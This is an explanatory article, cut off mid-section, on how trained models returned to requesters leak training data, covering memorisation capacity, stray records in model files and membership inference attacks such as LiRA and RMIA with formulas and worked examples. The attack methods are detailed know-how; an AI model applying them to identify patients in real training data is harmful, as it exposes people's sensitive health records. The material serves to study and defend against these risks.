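# Returning Trained Models to the People Who Request Them: Training-Data Leakage and Model Theft

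## What does it mean to return a trained model, and who asks for one?

Machine learning builds software from examples. A program adjusts a large set of numbers until they turn inputs, such as medical scans, into useful answers, and the result is a trained model. Often one organisation holds the examples and another wants the model. Returning a trained model means giving the finished model to the party that asked for it, while the data stay with their owner. This lets the recipient benefit from the data without receiving them, but the model carries information about the records it was trained on, so some of what the owner meant to keep private can leak through it. The recipient can also copy the model.

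Suppose a startup wants to sell software that finds tumours on MRI scans, but has no scans to train it on. A hospital has a large collection that its radiologists labelled over many years, but will not share them. The startup therefore asks the hospital for a model trained on those scans. *DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting shared training data, describes such deals as common in healthcare. Similarly, startups that build fraud detectors need transaction records from banks. The hospital is the data holder, the party that controls the private training data, and the startup is the requester.

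### What the hospital could hand back

The most cautious reply is a page of accuracy figures showing how many tumours the model caught on scans kept out of training and how many healthy patients it flagged. A staff member can read the page before it goes out. The startup learns whether its idea works but gets nothing it can sell. But the hospital cannot take the figures back, and Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that several summaries of the same data can together reveal more than each does alone.

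The hospital could go further and run the model on a batch of scans that the startup sends, returning only the predictions. If the startup can do this whenever it likes, through an online service, it has query access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines query access as the ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions or generated output. The model stays on the hospital's machines, and the hospital decides who may query it, how often, and whether the answer is only the label "tumour" or a probability to four decimal places. When someone publishes a new attack, the hospital can tighten the rules, retrain the model or shut the service down, but the startup keeps the answers it has already received.

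Or it could hand over the weights, the numbers that training has set. Anyone with the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers combine, has the model. The startup can run it on its own computers as often as it wants, without anyone counting its queries. It can study the weights, train the model further or give it to a business partner. It could also lose the model in a break-in. In their list of release types, Brännvall and colleagues say that the recipient can copy and examine the weights without limit and that the provider cannot withdraw them. Security researchers call an attack "black-box" when the attacker can only send queries and "white-box" when the attacker can also see the model's internals.

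Anyone may download an open-weight model, but a returned model goes to a known recipient, here the startup, which the hospital can bind by contract. Fewer people can therefore attack the model, at least at first, but the hospital still can't reliably recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, notes that hosting sites can take down a published model but nobody can undo the copies already made. A model shared privately under contract is no easier to withdraw, and the partner may later obtain information, for instance through someone else's data breach, that makes an old model more revealing. The hospital therefore has to put every protection in place before it sends the file.

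### How the data get into the weights

At the start of training the weights are usually random and the model's answers worthless. The training program feeds in a scan, or a small batch of them, and compares the model's answer with the radiologist's label. The size of the error is the *loss*. The program then works out, for each weight, in which direction and how strongly a small change would affect the loss. This quantity is the *gradient*. Finally it moves each weight a little way in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

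new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Training repeats this process batch by batch, making a small correction each time, for many thousands of batches, until the loss is low enough or the model does well on scans set aside for testing.

Each correction depends on particular patients. Hur and colleagues write training as a function, θ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), where the *x*'s are the training records, *f* is the training code and θ is the resulting model. Any model that works must depend on its training records, but how much of any one record remains in θ varies enormously. A linear regression has a handful of coefficients, each summarizing all the patients, while a large neural network can have billions of weights and the capacity to retain details of single records. Brännvall and colleagues therefore place trained models anywhere between an aggregate statistic and a copy of the original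 data.

Few developers now start from random weights if they can avoid it. Instead, they fine-tune a base model, which means they take a model its owner has already trained on broad, general data and continue training it on a smaller, specialised dataset. Suppose the startup's tumour finder begins as a general image model licensed from a third company. It then only has to learn what is particular to tumours from the hospital's scans, which takes far less data and computing than training from scratch.

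Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the base model. Another method, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that modifies its behaviour. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, a layer's adapter is two thin tables of numbers that are multiplied together to give a correction to the layer's full table of weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 (the rank is the width of the thin tables) adds 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the layer's original count.

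If the startup already has a licensed copy of the base model, the hospital can instead send only the adapter, without releasing any more of the base model. The hospital still risks exposing patient data, because the adapter contains everything the model learned from its patients in training. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lists adapters among the channels through which restricted results can leak.

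### Where the question comes up

Medical and social researchers mostly request trained models from a secure environment, a controlled computing facility also called a trusted research environment, safe haven or secure data environment. Approved users log in and work fairly freely on de-identified records. The main restriction is that staff must check anything users want to take out, a step called the release review, or airlock. Facilities designed this check for tables and regressions, where even a very large model might have a hundred or so coefficients. A machine-learning model can be a binary file with millions of parameters, which no person can read through (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023, *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*).

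One option is to keep the trained model in the secure environment that holds the data. Foresight, a model that predicts a patient's next medical events, was trained on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, which contain more than 10 billion events. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the trained model remains in the secure environment with the data. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the computing, have no access to the data, the model or its outputs. King's College London, one of the two universities behind the project, also describes the model and data as under strict NHS control. Researchers use the model inside the environment, and nobody receives a copy. Despite this arrangement, NHS England listed the project as paused in July 2025.

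Demand for such facilities will probably grow. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, requires researchers who reuse health records to work in a secure environment. It starts to apply in March 2027, and a further part in March 2029, according to EU Monitor's summary of *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). Companies may come for the computing as well as the data. Brännvall and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that gets de-identified data from a telecom operator and trains in a secure environment because it lacks suitable machines of its own. They expect more of this because of the AI factories, the computing centres that the EU is setting up around its supercomputers.

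Some platforms let outsiders train on data that they can neither download nor see. On a remote job server, the user sends in code, and the facility runs it and returns the results. In the version that Hur and colleagues study, a startup sends its training program to a cloud provider, a hospital sends its scans there too, and the startup receives the finished model. Special processors can seal the computation so that even the cloud provider cannot read what is inside, but sealing does not limit what the finished model reveals. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the model itself is the only thing that discloses information about the data in sealed training. The privacy of the scans therefore depends on what the startup can learn from the model it receives.

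Commercial data clean rooms apply a similar idea to companies that want to pool their data without showing it to each other. In AWS's machine-learning version, the partners settle at the start who will receive the trained model and who will receive only its predictions.

Federated learning moves the training to the data. Several hospitals each train a copy of one model on their own patients' scans and send the resulting changes in the weights, called updates, to a server. The server combines the updates and sends the improved model back, and the cycle repeats over many rounds. The scans never leave their hospital, but every hospital receives the model each round, so no one makes a single decision about whether to return it. Brännvall and colleagues treat the updates as repeated releases of weights. Adding the updates together before anyone sees them helps hide each hospital's update when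 many take part, but with only two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's.

Fine-tuning services are unusual because the customer both holds the data and requests the model. A company that owns a base model lets customers upload their data and adapts the model to it. The company has a reason to keep the weights, since the base model belongs to it. Some services give the customer the adapted weights, while others offer only query access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats fine-tuning access as a separate level between sending queries and downloading weights, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the example.

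### Who can lose what

Much writing on the subject looks at the data holder alone. In the running example at least three parties have something at stake.

| Party | In the example | What it can lose | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data holder | The hospital | Patients' records, and the value of a labelled collection that nobody else has | The recipient draws details of the records out of the model |
| Owner of the base model | The company that licenses out the general image model | Its technology | The recipient copies the weights or passes them on, or someone with query access builds an imitation |
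| Requester | The startup | Its training code and its finished model | The hospital or the cloud provider reads the code or keeps a copy of the model |

The patients are not in the table because they are not a party to the deal, though a leaked record harms them first. The parties in the other rows have conflicting interests. The hospital would like to read the startup's training code before letting it run on the scans, since training code can be written to hide records in a model. The startup regards that code as its main asset and does not want the hospital to read it. Hur and colleagues reject code inspection as a solution for this reason, and because there is no agreed definition of harmless training code.

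With more partners, the roles can overlap. Kotevska and colleagues imagine a national laboratory, a university, a hospital and a manufacturer training one model together. The hospital wants to protect its patients, and the manufacturer wants to keep its catalyst recipes secret. In such a consortium, the same institution may contribute data, run the computer, use the model and audit the others. It can also lose information that is in none of its records. For example, a hospital's participation in a given month can reveal which patients it is studying or where its research is heading. A curious partner might infer this by combining the released model, the public list of members and the timing of the training rounds, even if every safeguard worked as designed. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why checking the model for patient records could miss something the hospital cares about.

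The losses in the first two rows of the table have confusingly similar names. *Training-data extraction* takes data out of a model. For example, someone gives a text model the right opening words and it continues with a passage from a patient's file. *Model extraction* copies the model itself. A competitor might send the startup's tumour service many scans, record the answers, and use them to work out the weights or train a substitute that behaves similarly. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two terms in their glossary and reserve training-data extraction for generative models, which produce text or images. For a model that only classifies scans, the term is data reconstruction.

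The form of release determines which of these attacks the hospital has to worry about. A startup that has received the weights doesn't need model extraction, but it can try to recover records for as long as it likes. If the startup can only query the model, it can attempt both attacks, and extraction can help it recover records. Vassilev and colleagues observe that model extraction is often a step toward stronger attacks that require the weights.

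## How much of its training data does a trained model hold?

The amount of patient data that stays in the hospital's model depends first on the type of model. Some types need the original records to work, so their files include those records. Neural networks, the usual choice for scans and text, are harder to judge because the same network can learn a general pattern from most patients and keep details of a few.

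### Model types, from stored records to coefficients

A nearest-neighbour model hardly trains at all. It classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its stored collection, perhaps the closest five, and giving the most common answer among them. It needs the whole collection to do this, so a hospital that returns such a model also returns the training data.

A support vector machine keeps only some of its training records. It draws a boundary between two groups, such as patients who survived a hospital stay and patients who died. Only the patients closest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine where it runs. The common version stores those patients' records and compares each new patient with them using a kernel, a formula for how similar two patients are. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), guidance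 from a British programme for sensitive research data, gives an example using a public, anonymised dataset. The model predicted survival well, but its file contained exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records, and it could not work without them. The guidance suggests training another type of model, or keeping this one on a server that limits queries.

A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as "over 85?" and "on dialysis?", until each reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction for everyone who ends up there. The tree contains no rows of data, but a leaf can describe a single patient. If the training data included only one dialysis patient over 85, anyone who recognises that patient from the description can learn their outcome from the leaf. Preen and Smith (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification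 Models* that a tree divides people into cells as a published table does, so the usual minimum count per cell can also apply to leaves. The sample settings in DARE UK's guidance require at least five records per leaf. With a single tree, a reviewer with enough time can check every leaf by hand. A random forest combines many trees, and even if every leaf is large, a patient can be the only one who falls into a particular combination of leaves from different trees.

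*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) ranks six model types by how strongly they respond to duplicated rows, using up to 2,047 datasets. Naive Bayes, a simple probability model, responded least, followed by logistic regression, boosted trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and finally decision trees with no limit on their growth. Nearest-neighbour models probably rank below decision trees because they average over several neighbours, which partly hides each one in the predictions but gives no protection once the recipient has the model file.

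A linear regression with few coefficients is close to a summary statistic, and in one respect it reveals less than an average. If a hospital publishes the average stay of 100 patients and then of 101, anyone can work out the added patient's stay by subtraction. *Operationalising 'safe statistics'* (Ritchie) shows that the same subtraction fails for regression coefficients, since each depends on all the patients' values at once. A later paper, *Analyzing the disclosure risk of regression coefficients* (Ritchie, 2019), concludes that these coefficients pose no substantive risk in realistic settings.

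The exception is a coefficient that rests on one or two people. Suppose a hospital predicts length of stay from age and from whether the patient has a certain rare condition:

| Patient | Age | Rare condition | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | no | 3 |
| B | 50 | no | 6 |
| C | 60 | no | 5 |
| D | 70 | no | 8 |
| E | 50 | yes | 21 |

The best-fitting regression is

days = −2.2 + 0.14 × age + 16.2 × condition

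where *condition* is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Only E has it, so the fit sets the last coefficient to whatever makes E's error zero. Anyone who knows that E is 50 and the only such patient can calculate −2.2 + 7.0 + 16.2 = 21 days. If two patients had the condition, the formula would give the exact total of their two stays, and either of them could subtract their own to get the other's.

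Ritchie considers this too unlikely to matter, because the attacker must know that the category has one member and all that person's other values. He adds that the exceptions disappear if the researchers withhold some of the coefficients. Researchers can leave a coefficient out of an article, but a returned model needs all of them to make predictions. A larger dataset doesn't help either. Preen and Smith report that secure environments typically require at least ten more records than coefficients. A regression on 5,000 patients would easily meet that requirement and still reveal E's stay exactly.

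Nearly all neural networks fail the same rule. An image network with 20 million weights would need more than 20 million scans to pass. A network that fails may still hold very little about any patient, so researchers have had to find other ways to measure what it retains.

### Memorising a record and learning a pattern

A network has learned a pattern if it labels a scan correctly because other scans resemble it. It has memorised the scan's label if it gets the answer right only because that scan was in the training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turns this distinction into a quantity. One trains the model many times with the record and many times without it, and compares how often the result gives the record's label:

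memorisation = P(label, trained with the record) − P(label, trained without it)

For a typical tumour, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.97, which gives a memorisation of 0.02. For a tumour in a very unusual place, they might be 0.95 and 0.10, which gives 0.85.

Feldman argues that accuracy can require memorisation, so better training would not necessarily remove it. Many kinds of data have a long tail, with a few common types of case and a great many rare ones. In a dataset of *n* records, some types will appear exactly once. Some of these single cases belong to types that make up about 1/*n* of the population, so more cases like them will turn up later, and memorising the one example helps with those. Others are flukes or labelling errors that will never recur. The training program cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorise both to get the recurring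 types right.

His worked example has 50,000 records and 50,000 possible types, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the records are the only ones of their type. The best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that does not fit these records has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. The extra errors fall mostly on patients with unusual conditions, who would also be harmed most if the model did memorise their records.

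In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument on real images. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% portions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the models trained on each image with those trained without it. About 32% of the images had a memorisation of at least 0.3. Removing these images from training lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. For 1,298 test images, a single memorised training image made a significant difference, and the two images usually looked alike.

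So memorisation helps, though the gap between 3.4 and 2.6 points is modest. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. A hospital also should not assume that every memorised detail improves accuracy. Among tree-based models, Preen and Smith found no correlation between a model's accuracy and how easily an attacker could identify its training records, so some settings add risk without improving accuracy.

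Feldman's measure concerns labels. A classifier can memorise that one odd scan shows a tumour without storing the scan. A model that generates text or images is trained to produce the content of its training records, so it can memorise a whole sentence or picture.

### How many bits fit in a weight

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much data text models can store in total by training them on strings of random tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Random strings share no pattern, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored something about that string. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives the string probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits. If that comes to 200 bits, the model has stored the other 504.

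Morris and colleagues added more strings until the total stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one weight). The version published in 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?* gives the same estimate.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can hold 450 megabytes. Its weights take up two to four gigabytes on disk at the usual precisions. The 450 megabytes are equivalent to 225,000 clinical letters of 2,000 characters each, or more if the model in effect compresses them. But everything the model memorises has to share this space, and if it is spread evenly over ten million letters, each gets 45 bytes, less than a sentence. Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceed the capacity, models memorise less about their particular training set and rely more on general patterns. Because memorisation is so uneven, the average is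 a poor guide to how much a model holds about any one patient.

The estimate also depends on what the model has to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to small networks trained on random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The range for a model with a billion parameters is therefore roughly 100 to 450 megabytes.

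An adapter sent on its own can hold less training data than a full model, but still a lot. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test on low-rank adapters and measured 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained all the weights of the same small model. They calculate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 40 million parameters of its own, could hold about 10 megabytes. That is 5,000 of the same letters. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the amounts stored were still rising slowly when training ended.

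### What makes a model memorise more

Ordinary training uses only a small part of this capacity, and what it does store is mostly what the model could not have predicted. Tan and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning an adapter with 2.2 million parameters in the usual way, on correct answers. On a set of 2,000 addition problems, the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to those problems, or a tenth of a bit per problem. The base model could already do most of the sums, so there was little to memorise. In a second set they planted random eight-digit identifiers for fictitious users, which no pattern could supply. Each identifier carried 26.4 bits, and the adapter stored far more of them:

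| Times in the training set | Bits stored, on average | Equally likely candidates left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 6 |

Without the adapter there would be about 90 million candidates. A patient's hospital number or phone number is this kind of content. The training method also affected what the adapter stored. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for correct answers it produced itself, the adapter stored nothing about the identifiers, because the model never guessed one.

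Repetition has a similar effect on images. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes an image generator trained on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with 64 of the pictures repeated between 2 and 800 times. Of 50,000 images the model generated, 16,605 were copies of a repeated picture. On the paper's measure of memorisation, pictures that appeared once scored almost the same as pictures the model had never seen (0.142 and 0.137), while those that appeared eight times or more scored 1.04 to 1.43. Most of the rise came within the first eight copies, and a further hundredfold increase in repetition raised the score by a factor of only 1.38. Removing exact duplicates is therefore an easy precaution, but hospital data also contain near-duplicates, such as follow-up scans of one patient or paragraphs that doctors paste from one letter into the next.

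A model can train many times on a record that appears only once in its dataset. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, reviews evidence that word-for-word memorisation needs repetition, and that apparent cases after a single exposure are often texts built from a template. This is reassuring for huge datasets that a model sees once, but a hospital with a small dataset will usually run through it several times. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), 16 passes produced near-perfect memorisation in a model with 7 billion parameters, whether the dataset had 200 examples or 3,200. *Position* also reports that models memorise more of the data they see late in training, and a hospital that fine-tunes a licensed base model trains it on patient records last.

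Larger models can store more training data, and they may also store more per parameter. On one small base model, Tan and colleagues found that an adapter with 16 times as many parameters stored about 23 times as many bits. *Memory Dial* (2026), which compares six model designs under training that deliberately encourages memorisation, also found that larger models responded more strongly to that training. For medical image generators, *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) identifies small or uniform patient groups as another cause of memorisation, and notes that stopping training early can reduce it.

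The hospital can act on most of these factors before it trains. It can remove duplicates and identifiers, choose a smaller model and limit the number of training passes over the data. Outliers are harder to deal with, because deleting the unusual patients would leave a model that fails on people like them.

### Records in the files around the weights

The file or folder that contains a model's weights may hold data about individuals even if the weights themselves hold almost none. Most stray data get into the file by accident, though a malicious requester might also hide records in the weights on purpose. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) lists what a saved model can include besides its weights: the architecture, the training settings, details of the dataset such as variable names, and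 the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. Many tools save the optimiser's state by default so that training can resume later, but a startup that only wants to use the model doesn't need it. This state often includes running averages of recent gradients, which are computed from the last batches of patients' data.

Text models come with a vocabulary, a list of the words or word fragments they take as input. If the hospital builds the vocabulary from its own correspondence, a rare surname can become an entry. Models for tabular data need preprocessing tables that turn raw values into numbers. A table that gives each postcode or diagnosis its own code lists every one in the training data, including those that only one patient has. A table that scales incomes to between 0 and 1 stores the lowest and highest incomes, each of which may belong to one person.

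The rest is left over from development. Programmers often save a few real records as test inputs, or leave rows of patient data displayed in a notebook. Training logs may contain file names that include patient numbers, or the examples that the model got most wrong, which are likely to be the unusual patients. Anyone who opens the folder can find this data without an attack. The hospital can avoid most of this leakage by copying the weights into a new file, adding only what the startup needs to run the model, and reading through the additions before sending them.

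## Can the recipient tell whose records were used for training?

Even a clean file of weights can reveal who was in the training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's record, such as a scan, and uses the model's outputs to work out whether the model was trained on it.

### When membership is sensitive

What the attacker learns depends on how the hospital chose its records. If it trained the model only on patients with HIV, an attacker who can tell that a person's record was used learns that the person has HIV, even if no field in the data mentions the disease. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives mental health studies and addiction treatment programmes as similar cases.

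A tumour-detection model trained on both ill and healthy patients reveals less, because membership in the training data only shows that someone had an MRI scan at that hospital. For Foresight, membership shows almost nothing, because nearly everyone in England is in the data.

The attacker needs the record, or most of it. For example, an insurer may have a scan that came with a claim. If one field is missing, the attacker can try each possible value. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) describes testing a person's record with the diagnosis set to AIDS, then cancer, and so on, to see which version was in the training data. Attackers who try to recover whole records also use membership inference to check their guesses.

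### Comparing models with and without the record

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a record with a low loss is more likely than average to be one of them. The simplest attack labels every record with a loss below a chosen cut-off a member of the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 images. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. The attack did much better on the 1% with the highest loss, all of which were non-members.

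Some images are so easy that a network gets them right whether or not it has trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) makes the same point about attacks on text models. If an attacker uses one cut-off for all records, they cannot tell an easy record that was never in the training data from a hard one that was.

The attacker therefore needs to know how well the model would do on this record if the hospital had left it out of the training data. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) estimates this with reference models, also called shadow models. The attacker trains these to imitate the hospital's model, using similar data that includes the record for half of the models. Feldman's measure of memorisation also compares models trained with and without a given record.

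For each reference model, the attacker notes the probability *p* that it gives to the record's correct label and converts it into a score:

φ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This stretches out the probabilities close to 0 and 1, where a well-trained model's answers crowd together, so that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to those that did not, with μ_out and σ_out. Then the attacker gets the score from the hospital's model and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

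Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Suppose the hospital's model gives the correct label a probability of 97% on each of two scans, which is a score of 3.5, and all the curves have a standard deviation of 1:

| Scan | Average score without the scan | Average score with it | Score from the hospital's model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual tumour | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 20 |
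| Typical tumour | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The same answer is strong evidence that the hospital trained on the unusual scan and weak evidence that it did not train on the typical one. If the curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test based on this score finds more members at the same false-alarm rate.

Most of the attack's compute goes into training reference models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them, each on a random half of the data, so that every image was used to train about 128. The attacker can use the same set to test many records, but testing a new record requires training new models that include it. An offline version avoids this by using only models trained without the record and checking whether the hospital's model is suspiciously more confident on it than they are. Carlini and colleagues report that this version finds at most a fifth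 fewer members than the full attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports a much larger drop on CIFAR-10, from 10.3% of members to 3.3%.

A cheaper successor, RMIA, needs only one or two reference models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, compare the record *x* with many random records *z* from the same population:

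LR(*x*, *z*) = [*p*(*x*) / *p*_ref(*x*)] ÷ [*p*(*z*) / *p*_ref(*z*)]

Here *p* is the hospital's model's confidence in the correct label, and *p*_ref is the average confidence of the reference models. If these are 0.97 and 0.73 for the unusual scan, the first bracket is 1.33, so the hospital's model is a third more confident than the reference models are on average. The attacker computes the same ratio for each of the random scans. The unusual scan's final score is the share of random scans whose ratios are lower than its own by a set margin, and the attacker flags it as a member if this share is high enough.

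With one or two reference models, RMIA found two to four times as many training records as earlier attacks at low false-alarm rates. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also claim that it beats LiRA with any number of reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez disagree, citing later comparisons in which LiRA did better once the attacker had more than 128. Both attacks need only the model's answers, but a startup that has the weights can run them without limit.

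### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Carlini and colleagues imagine two attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first harms anyone.

They therefore propose fixing the false positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags, at a very low value such as 0.1%, and reporting the true positive rate, the share of members it finds. On CIFAR-10, LiRA was only slightly more accurate than the simple loss attack (63.8% versus 59.4%), but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 8.4% of the members and the loss attack found none. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 types of object instead of ten, LiRA found 27.6% of the members at the same false positive rate.

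Even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms, because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose the startup has scans of 100,000 people, and the hospital trained on 1,000 of them. An attack that finds 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% correctly flags 100 people. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,000, which is 99 people, so about half the flags are wrong. In general, if a share π of the candidates are members,

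share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

Jebreel and Sánchez measured almost exactly this case. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, LiRA identified 10.2% of the training records ("members") at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When 1% of the candidates were members, 51% of the records it flagged were members. That share rose to 92% when a tenth of the candidates were members and 99% when half were.

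The attacker can also raise the cut-off, which flags fewer records but makes each flag more likely to be correct. At a false positive rate of about 0.002%, LiRA found 4% of the members of the same model. In the example, that would be 40 correct flags and 2 wrong ones.

### How much data makes a record hard to find

The hospital can lower the risk by training on more patients. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, measured how quickly it falls. They took networks already trained on general photographs, fitted a new final layer to each of six smaller datasets, and attacked the results with LiRA. The dataset closest to the running example is Patch Camelyon, which consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue with and without cancer:

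| Images per class | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 256 | 3.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.9% |
| 16,384 | 0.3% |
| 65,536 | 0.2% |

Random guessing would find 0.1%. The excess over guessing falls roughly with the square root of *S*, the number of examples per class:

TPR − FPR ≈ constant / √*S*

Tobaben and colleagues derive this from a simplified classifier that represents each class by the average of its *S* training examples. One record shifts that average by an amount proportional to 1/*S*. The other records, which the attacker does not know, make it vary at random by an amount proportional to 1/√*S*. The ratio of the shift to the random variation is therefore proportional to 1/√*S*, and it limits how well the attack can work. To halve the excess, the hospital needs four times as many patients.

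The risk depends on the number of patients per class, so a large dataset spread over many diagnoses can still be risky. LiRA identified 11.4% of members when each of CIFAR-100's classes had 128 images (12,800 in all), and 46% when each of CIFAR-10's ten classes had eight.

These figures are averages over all the images. Tobaben and colleagues also tracked the most exposed image in Patch Camelyon, and its risk fell much more slowly as the number of images grew, with an exponent of about −0.27 instead of −0.5. Ten times as many images would cut the average excess by about two thirds, but would cut the excess for the most exposed image by less than half.

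One estimate of how much data would be enough uses a standard from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the outcome of training. When its main parameter, epsilon, is set to 1, an attack can be at most about 2.7 times as likely to flag a record that was in the training data as one that was not. At a false positive rate of 10%, a two-class model would need 160 examples per class to meet this standard for the average record and 7 million per class for the most exposed record. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would need 19,000 per class even for the average record.

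The 7 million figure is extrapolated from datasets about a hundredth of that size, so it is only a rough guide. The formula may also underestimate the risk for networks trained from scratch, which were more vulnerable than it predicted.

### Language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run against large language models because the attacker has to train many similar models. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a small model that they had trained for 20 passes over about half a million sentences, and correctly identified 1.4% of those sentences as training data at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

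*Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested LiRA at a much larger scale, on models of up to a billion parameters, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. LiRA did better than chance, but in realistic settings a random training text scored higher than a random text outside the training set less than 70% of the time. For many individual texts, the attack's decision varied so much between training runs that it was no better than a coin flip.

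A hospital should be careful about relying on this. Those models learned from an enormous collection of text, while a hospital that fine-tunes a text model trains it repeatedly on a small set of letters, so it is probably easier to tell which patients' letters were used.

Other researchers had reported more success against large models with attacks that needed less computation, but many of their tests were faulty. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2025) examines eight published test sets in which the members and non-members came from different sources or periods. In some, the members were older texts and the non-members had appeared after the model's training. A simple rule that didn't use the model, such as looking for recent dates in a text, separated the two groups better than the attacks did. Neither a high nor a low score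 on such a test is evidence of whether a model leaks. Carlini's and Tobaben's teams avoided the problem by splitting a single pool of records at random.

### The case that these attacks are weak

Domingo-Ferrer argues that membership inference rarely reveals anything for certain. In his example, Alice wants to know whether a model's training data included her neighbour Neil. She knows a few facts about him, such as his age, job and postcode, and discovers that a record with these values was in the data. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same values, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data do cover the whole population, Alice already knew that he was in them. She could still learn his income, but only if everyone who shares those values earns about the same.

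This works well for tables with a few coarse columns, but less well for an MRI scan or a long medical history, because hardly anyone else could have the same one. Domingo-Ferrer also accepts that if everyone in the training data has the same disease, membership reveals it. The attacker can then learn something new even if the data do not cover the whole population.

Jebreel and colleagues also criticize how researchers test the attacks. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and found none that worked reliably, with a reasonable amount of computation, on a model that someone might actually use. Such a model should be nearly as accurate as the best available and should not be overfitted, meaning that it does not do much better on its training data than on new data. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, only 7 involved a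 model that met both standards. In 16 of the 61 combinations, at least 95% of the records flagged as members would be members if a tenth of the candidates were.

Jebreel and Sánchez then checked what happens to LiRA when the model is better. They trained CIFAR-10 models in the ordinary way, then with extra measures against overfitting, such as random changes to the images and switching off parts of the network at random during training. Finally they combined these measures with fine-tuning a base model:

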